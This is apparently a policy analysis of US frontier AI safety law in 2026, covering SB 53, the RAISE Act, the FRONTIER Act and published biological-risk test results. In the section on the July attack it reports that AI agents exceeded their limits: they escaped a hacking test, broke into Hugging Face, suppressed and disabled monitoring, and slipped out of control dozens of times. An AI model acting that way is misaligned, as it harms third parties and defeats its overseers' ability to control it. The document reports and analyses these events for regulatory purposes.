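The first public accusation of an SB 53 violation came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

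The missing safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting against its developer, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with high cyber risk. OpenAI called this a misreading. It had written in the system card published with the model that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

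OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said the system card was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

The test results were also disputed. OpenAI judged the model's autonomy using "proxy evaluations", which test related abilities, and the opinion of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to want to see the proxy tests and the score that would have changed OpenAI's judgement, though it does not prove that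 GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed OpenAI's threshold.

An ambiguous framework would help OpenAI if the state accused it of making a misleading statement, because the company could argue that it had read the framework reasonably and acted in good faith. That defence does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and might find a breach even if OpenAI sincerely believed it had complied. OpenAI's position is also awkward if the system card changed the rule instead of explaining it, because a material change to a framework needs a published justification.

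Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. His October press release on OpenAI covers cybersecurity incidents and his office's other AI work but does not mention the Codex complaint. He has not publicly said that he has looked into it.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". SB 53 requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. If OpenAI's framework had contained no special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, the company could have released the same model with the same protections and the Midas Project would have had no complaint under the law, even though the danger to the public would have been the same.

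A company can avoid this kind of accusation by promising less. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each weakened or dropped pledges to halt development when models approached certain levels of danger, according to KQED. SB 53 does not forbid this if the companies disclose and justify material changes to their frameworks. Vague promises are also safer for a company because breaches are harder to identify. xAI's old rule that a model must lie less than half the time was a poor measure of catastrophic risk, but anyone could see when a model failed it.

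Companies can also put their legally binding promises in a separate document from their other promises. OpenAI may have done this three months after the Codex release, when it announced a Frontier Governance Framework in addition to its older Preparedness Framework. If only the newer document counts as the framework under SB 53, OpenAI could break a promise that appears only in the older one without breaching the law's duty to comply with its framework. A false statement about managing catastrophic risk would still be unlawful wherever the company made it.

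Even so, the episode shows that publication has some benefit. An outside group found the alleged breach by comparing a framework with a system card, much as AI Lab Watch did with xAI's coding model in 2025. Such a mismatch, which was embarrassing then, could now lead to a penalty.

### The July attack and the attorney general's lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack because nobody was hurt and there was no catastrophic harm, and because the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

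The first reason is sound for the three categories that depend on harm. The second reads the exclusion more broadly than the text archived by AGORA, which excludes only deception of the developer in an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Its duty to report the escape therefore depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI to get past its controls and, if so, whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Exploiting a software flaw, as these models did, is not obviously deception, so OpenAI had a good argument for not reporting the escape.

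A later disclosure, from early October, comes closer to meeting the definition. OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did so by deception and the risk was serious enough, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the state. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

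In August, OpenAI proposed amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the cost of such monitoring could protect established companies like OpenAI from smaller competitors. The legislature could address most of that objection by applying the new duty only to large developers, as it did with the framework and test summary requirements.

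Bonta announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, then sued OpenAI on 16 November (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

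OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

The allegation about internal policies resembles a claim under SB 53, but the caption of the complaint cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. An unfair competition claim in California can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 may still be relevant to the case. The older laws probably suit Bonta better because he wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its testing environments, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a financial penalty. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he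 seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. That is far below SB 53's maximum, though a court might count many more violations.

The lawsuit also shows how little information SB 53 entitles the state to. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing some incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, the state's top law enforcement officer was struggling to obtain information that the EU's AI Office could demand under Article 91 or get by examining the model itself. Bonta learned about the 80 losses of control through an investigation that began after a victim went public.

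There is little evidence on how well other companies have complied. SB 53 does not require any agency to compare transparency reports with the tests behind them. The annual state reports that start in 2027 will contain anonymised information about critical incidents and employee complaints, so they will not show whether a particular developer's summary was fair. For now, groups like the Midas Project do most of the checking, and they can see only what companies publish.

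### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53. It would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have set a safety standard independent of a company's own promises. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and replaced much of the bill with language based on SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

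The amended act still differs from SB 53 in three ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates a frontier AI office with power to write rules, housed in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers.

That office could matter more than the higher penalties. If it used its power to specify what a summary of test results must contain, such as the scores, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place, companies would probably publish the same document everywhere. The shorter reporting deadline applies only to events that the law defines as incidents, which do not include a dangerous score on a biology test.

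### Audits in Illinois and California's 2026 laws

Illinois' SB 315 requires an independent audit every year from 2028. California's SB 53 has no such requirement. It requires a large developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, and a company that used none can comply by saying so. The six companies that signed the September accord also promised to work with external auditors, but they can abandon that promise without breaking a law.

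An auditor with access to internal records could have helped with the Codex dispute by examining the proxy tests and checking whether OpenAI had decided how to interpret its framework before the release or after the complaint. But checking whether a company followed its own framework cannot make up for a weak framework. Yearly audits are also slow for an industry that replaces its leading models every few months, so an auditor may discover that a summary was misleading only after most users have moved on to the next model.

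California passed two further laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, on who does this checking. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to approve private organisations that would assess AI systems, and AB 1405 as a proposal for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Developers usually choose and pay their auditors, so state vetting could make audit findings more credible, but it would not by itself give the public a right to read them.

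## The FRONTIER Act and other bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would make developers publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. The larger developers would also have to pay outsiders to check their safety work. States could no longer enforce their own rules on those subjects. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. By early December Congress had not passed it, and Trahan was rewriting it.

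### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models. These duties and the limit on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

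The draft also dealt with research funding, school lessons and job training, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its drafters split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

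The sponsors changed those rules considerably in seven weeks. The July bill has no expiry date, and its limit on state laws is narrower than the draft's. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while the draft allowed 15 days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It also lacks the whistleblower protections that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists in the draft.

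### Which developers and risks it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations, and then sorts developers by money:

- A frontier developer has trained a model above the threshold, or has started to.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenue of more than $50 million, and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, over the previous three years.
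- A very large frontier developer has had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

A company's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The spending test closes much of the gap that SB 53 leaves for well-funded start-ups with few customers. A start-up with almost no revenue would still stay out of the large tier, however much it spent.

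Commerce could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. That is a mistake if training methods keep improving, because a developer may one day build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The bill directs officials to consider such advances when they set the thresholds, but does not let them lower the compute threshold in response.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in California's SB 53, but it includes help with a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available. A developer's tests of how much its model helps human hackers would therefore count as tests for catastrophic risk, though they may not under SB 53.

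### The framework and its annual audit

The bill would require large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, as California's SB 53 does. The framework would have to cover much the same subjects, including how test results affect decisions to release a model or use it inside the company.

California leaves the content of these frameworks to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements within 180 days of the bill becoming law and review them every year. The quality of the frameworks would depend heavily on those requirements. The Under Secretary could simply restate the list in the bill, or could require thresholds specific enough for an outsider to tell when a model had crossed them.

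Every year, each large developer must hire an auditor to check whether it followed its framework. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, although the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report.

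The bill contradicts itself about whether Commerce may read the whole audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted version on request. Another requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under the same section to send the Under Secretary the full text. Congress would need to resolve this, because a regulator that saw only the public version could not tell whether a company had redacted trade secrets or information that was merely embarrassing.

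### What developers must publish about test results

The bill requires every frontier developer to publish a "transparency report" before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the report is the same basic product information that SB 53 requires. Summaries of the bill, such as the one in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, refer to "model cards" instead.

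The report must also include "information relating to" each catastrophic risk assessment the developer conducted under its framework, and to "the results of each such assessment". It must cover to what extent the developer used outsiders and what other steps it took under the framework.

This wording may not require developers to report the test results themselves. Information relating to a result need not include the result, and another clause describes the contents of the report as "summaries". As under SB 53, a developer could argue that one sentence saying a model stayed below its threshold is enough. The Under Secretary can set formats and procedures for the reports, and could try to use that power to require scores, numbers of attempts and the tools a model had. Developers must provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it much easier to compare companies if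 the summaries contained numbers.

The requirement also covers only assessments under a framework. Only large developers must have a framework, so a smaller developer without one may have no results to publish. Tests unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as measuring how often malicious emails hijack a model, are not covered.

The bill also has a drafting error. It defines "assessment" as a review by a licensed verification organisation, which, read literally, would exclude the developer's own tests from the transparency report. A court would probably reject this reading, because the report must cover assessments conducted under the developer's framework and because most developers would have no licensed verifier. Still, it would be better to correct the definition than to rely on a court.

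Developers may redact a report on the same grounds as in California, or to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". They must explain each redaction and send Commerce the unredacted report. SB 53 only requires developers to keep the unredacted report, so federal officials would see more than California's do, though still not the test records behind the report.

A developer may also delay publishing its report if, for security reasons, it releases a model under confidentiality obligations, for instance to a few companies that want to find flaws in their own systems. It must give Commerce the report by the day of that limited release and publish it when other customers get the model.

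The ban on false statements is weaker than California's. It covers only statements in transparency reports that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. A misleading claim about a model's safety in a blog post or an interview would not violate it.

### Licensed verifiers

The annual auditor checks whether a developer did what it promised. For very large developers, the bill also requires an "independent verification organization" to judge whether those promises are good enough.

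The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if its model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is the bill's most important departure from state law, because a company could no longer comply just by setting a high threshold and staying below it. The standard is also very hard to apply, because a verifier would have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small and uncertain chance of a pandemic. A verifier that wanted to please its client could approve almost any commercially valuable model by assuming large enough benefits.

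To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests, methods and staff. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. The licensed verifier then gets timely access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. This access covers models used only inside the company as well as those on the market, which avoids the argument over whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models.

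The verifier must report at least every six months. It sends each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over a draft before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will correct any weaknesses, and the verifier has another seven to give an opinion on whether those corrections are enough. If a new ability or other new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. It has 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

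The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an earlier finding. This would be valuable after a suspiciously good result, since a second team could repeat the test and try harder to elicit the model's capabilities.

The developer would have to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of each six-monthly report within 30 days. Commerce and the Justice Department could ask for the full report and its supporting material, but journalists could not use the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public records law, to obtain what Commerce holds. Federal officials or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they think goes too far, but ordinary readers could not.

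| Information | The public | Commerce Department | Auditor or verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments of a released model | Information about the results, with redactions | The same report without redactions | The records it reasonably needs |
| Risks from models used internally | Only what a verifier's published report contains | A summary, normally every three months | The records it reasonably needs |
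| Critical safety incidents | Nothing under the bill's reporting rules | A report on each incident | The records it reasonably needs |
| Verifier's six-monthly report | A summary and a redacted copy | The full report | The full report |
| Raw test records | Nothing | On request, if they support a verifier's report | Those it reasonably needs |

Raw records would mostly stay with the developer and the people it hires. Officials would have an express right to see them only for very large developers, through the verifier's supporting material. The EU's AI Office has broader powers, which cover every provider of a general-purpose model.

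### How a verifier loses its licence

The bill would require the Under Secretary to write rules under which a verifier must lose its licence if it submits a misleading plan, fails to follow its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, loses its independence, uses obsolete methods or neglects its duties under the bill.

A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to have acceptable protection, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to make it. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing.

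The threat of losing a licence matters because little else would discipline a careless verifier. The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that negligently missed an obvious flaw would therefore not be liable, even for a billion dollars of damage.

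Policy Gradients, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports licensing because verifiers can update their methods as models change, while technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this approach, favors verifiers competing and being held accountable for real-world outcomes.

Competition could just as easily lower standards. Developers choose their own verifier, and a lenient one may attract more business. Because catastrophes are rare, it might operate for years before anything exposed its leniency. For the system to work, the Under Secretary would have to repeat assessments and revoke licences before a disaster. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report annually on how independent verifiers are and whether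 there are enough of them.

Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of Commerce licensing the first one able to take on the work, so the requirement would never take effect if nobody qualified for a licence. If Commerce took the full 180 days allowed to write the licensing rules, no company would need a verifier until about 18 months after the bill became law.

### Incidents, penalties and emergency orders

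Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The public could also submit reports. The department would have to keep reports confidential, and from 2028 it would send Congress and the president an annual account that doesn't name companies.

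Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore have a much weaker case for not having to report the July attack on Hugging Face than it had under SB 53. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could dispute whether an agent that stayed on the company's servers had escaped.

A developer that breaks the reporting and transparency rules could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. A report published 30 days late could therefore cost the developer up to $30 million. State attorneys general who join the scheme would receive incident reports and could sue for penalties or a court order. If the US Attorney General brought a case over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

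The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written reasons and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could carry up to ten years in prison.

No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds. A directive like the one that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have to follow this procedure if the government justified it by citing an imminent catastrophe. The Secretary would have to publish any final order, with redactions, so other developers could learn what kind of evidence leads to a suspension.

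### Which state laws would fall

Section 9 stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The transparency category expressly includes the "results, methodologies, benchmarks, or thresholds of testing, evaluation, or red-teaming". A company might argue over whether a law already in force imposes anything "new", but the sponsors' intention is clear from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

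States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue. SB 53's employee protections might also survive, because they do not clearly belong to any of the three areas. A state could perhaps even ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as New York's legislature tried to do in 2025, although such a ban would be stricter than the state laws that would be preempted.

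Section 9 also protects too many developers. The bill's duties apply to developers of models above 10^26 operations, but section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model. If tests showed that a smaller model could help with a biological weapon, states could not require its developer to disclose the results, and the bill would not require it either.

Section 9 also has a timing problem. It has no separate start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would not need a federal framework or compliance audit for at least a year after that. Until then, California could no longer enforce its framework rules, and Commerce would have nothing to enforce in their place. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying section 9 until the federal duties begin.

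### The argument over pre-emption

Supporters of pre-emption want companies to follow one set of rules. Scott Peters, a Democrat who sponsored the bill with Obernolte and Trahan, prefers "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" to different rules in fifty states, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state rules hurt small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

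This is a better argument for a national privacy law than for section 9. A small business that uses AI does not train models with 10^26 operations. The frontier laws in California and New York are also similar enough for one framework to satisfy much of both. CCIA estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that nearly all of this is extra tax revenue, and that the estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which section 9 would not affect.

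A more persuasive argument is that catastrophic risks cross state borders and that the Commerce Department could hire experts whom most states could not. Federal officials can also use classified information when they judge a test. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah and a critic of pre-emption, said in the same debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. These points support having a federal law, but they do not by themselves show that states should be barred from adding to it.

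Fiefia objected mainly to the June draft's three-year ban on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". H.R. 9925 sets no end date, so his objection applies even more strongly to that bill. In June, he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter warning that the industry would use the draft's pre-emption clause to challenge state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia had reason to doubt federal intentions, because in February the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to his own bill, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill died in the Senate.

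Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then resolve any direct conflict between state and federal rules. EPIC also disputes that the president or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can displace state laws without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If EPIC is right, opponents of state regulation need a statute, which gives Democrats bargaining power. Congress has already rejected pre-emption twice. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach pre-emption to a defence bill also failed.

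### Companies and safety groups

OpenAI has supported outside audits without endorsing the whole bill. In July, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued that similar state laws could create a national standard before Congress acts, an approach he called "reverse federalism". OpenAI and Anthropic both helped to shape the laws in New York and Illinois, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A federal bill based on those laws would therefore face less resistance from the companies, so their support would be weak evidence that it would impose strict requirements on them. Anthropic has also drafted its own bill, which the press reported on 16 October.

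Safety groups have wanted more, and one quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected that draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Peters credited researchers and civil society advocates with improving the July version.

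Fathom praised that version but saw a serious gap in it, because officials could act against a model only once a catastrophe was imminent. The group wanted them to be able to make a company correct known weaknesses earlier. Under H.R. 9925, if a verifier tells Commerce that a company's protections are inadequate, the company can publish a redacted copy of the finding and keep selling the model. The main pressure on it to change would come from publicity and the verifier's next report.

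### Rival bills

Other proposals in Congress differ in who would get the information and what they could do with it. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act that would set deadlines of seven days for reports to the Commerce Department and 48 hours for reports to Congress. Lawmakers would hear about individual incidents under his bill, while the FRONTIER Act would give them only an annual account without names.

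A Senate measure reported on 24 September would have the FTC enforce its rules. The agency has long dealt with companies that deceive consumers. It should be able to compare a published safety claim with the records behind it, but would need new staff to judge whether a biology test was hard enough.

A separate Senate draft combines a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, with a power to block models. The duty encourages testing, because a developer that never looked for a danger would struggle to show that it had been careful. But as with existing liability laws, test results might emerge only in court, too late for officials deciding whether to block a model.

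A bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the government do the testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and forbid developers to release their most advanced systems without taking part. Officials could then compare their own results with the company's. A classified programme of this kind could examine weapons risks more thoroughly than a private verifier, but the public would depend on the government to describe what it found.

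Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed requiring AI companies to obtain federal charters and renew them every ten years. Isolated government facilities would test high-risk systems before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Congress would have to approve charters for companies valued at $1 billion or more, so those approvals would depend on a political vote rather than a technical judgement about safety.

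### After the November elections

In September, Obernolte hoped that the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. He thought the pieces of the original package could then be combined into a single bill for a vote in December. But Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They then had less reason to accept terms negotiated under a Republican majority.

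On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. Its main change is "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. The bill would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, expand independent verification, and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which is close to what Fathom had asked for. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would broaden incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

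A federal floor, which would leave more protective state laws in place, would answer the strongest objection to section 9, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, which is weaker than a 72-hour deadline, while its ban on false statements is stronger than the one in H.R. 9925. If officials or courts compared whole laws, California might lose both rules. Comparing each provision separately would preserve the ban but leave companies with the mix of state and federal duties that they want Congress to remove.

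Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress, so she would have to introduce a new bill after the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats could pass it in the House on their own. In the Senate they would be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and Trump, whose administration wants a "minimally burdensome national standard", could veto it. Democrats may be able to win over some Republicans. Moran is one of three chairs of an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that House members from both parties launched in November.

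## Published test results on biological weapons risk

Leading developers already publish much more about biological weapons risk than the one-sentence summary that would probably satisfy SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a system card in 2026 with a long section on the subject, and the two cards together describe nearly twenty chemical and biological tests. The cards show what readers could learn if a law required more than a summary, but also what a long card can leave unclear.

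### How developers test for it

The cheapest tests are question sets, such as the virology questions on which xAI compared Grok 4 with human experts. Harder sets cover tacit knowledge, the practical skills that scientists learn in the lab and rarely write down, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy.

Developers also give models research tasks, along with data and software. For example, a model might have to predict which variants of a harmless virus's shell will assemble properly. The tester checks the predictions against unpublished laboratory measurements, which the model cannot have memorised in training.

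Neither method shows whether a person would get further with the model than without it. Researchers call that difference "uplift", and the best way to measure it is to randomly assign people to work with or without the model. In weapons research, participants usually write a plan for experts to grade, because nobody could responsibly carry it out.

### Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* of 9 June 2026 covers one model in two forms. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has filters that block much work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, has the relevant filters lifted.

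Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

The results for CB-1 were mixed. Mythos 5 scored 56% on a set of virology questions, against an expert average of 22.1%. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. In another test, the model had to design DNA orders that would get past suppliers' checks. It produced workable designs for two of ten pathogens, below the ten at which Anthropic's lowest level of concern begins.

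Anthropic treats the model as CB-1 anyway. It had been unable to rule out CB-1 for weaker models and would have needed compelling evidence to rule it out for this stronger one, so the scores had little influence on the decision. The model's score of 0.77 was lower than an earlier model's 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps the marking scheme rewards.

CB-2 was harder to judge. The strongest evidence that the model had reached it came from an exercise in which six pairs had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each pair consisted of a biologist and an expert in using AI models, and three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all the pairs with one. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

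Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every pair had the model, so the exercise cannot show how the non-specialists would have done without it. Six pairs is also a very small sample. If all six had been equally good, at least two non-specialist pairs would still have had a one in five chance of finishing ahead of every specialist pair.

Other evidence suggested a lower risk. Five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, but every plan had critical gaps. Experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas, presented overly optimistic plans, and sometimes identified a flaw in a request but proceeded anyway. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

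Readers can follow this reasoning, but they can't tell what result would have changed Anthropic's decision. Anthropic set "benchmarks of notable capability" for its research tasks, such as outscoring three-quarters of 57 human participants, and Mythos 5 passed several of them. Passing does not mean that a model has reached CB-2. Anthropic based its decision on weaknesses that experts noticed while working with the model, and it does not say how minor those weaknesses would have to be for the model to reach CB-2.

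The card contains warnings that a one-sentence summary would have left out. Anthropic thinks the model can probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and raise their chances of success. It also thinks a sophisticated state that tried hard could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered model, for instance by stealing its weights. It rates the risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

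Later decisions build on this one. In July, Anthropic did not treat Claude Opus 5 as CB-2 because it judged that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. If the June judgement was wrong, the July one may be wrong too. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a group of outside reviewers agreed with the September decision based on the public evidence, but were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached it. The human exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that a task on designing RNA sequences did not draw out the model's full ability. Human participants could spend up to three hours on it, while the model was limited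 to about $50 worth of text, so the reviewers estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the resources. They could make this estimate only because Anthropic had published both limits.

### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives a number and a threshold for every biology test that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI's "High" level means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Four question sets serve as indicators:

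| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols (108) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge (60) | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Most of the thresholds are the score of a scientist at about the 80th percentile. For tacit knowledge, OpenAI used the experts' most common answer to each question.

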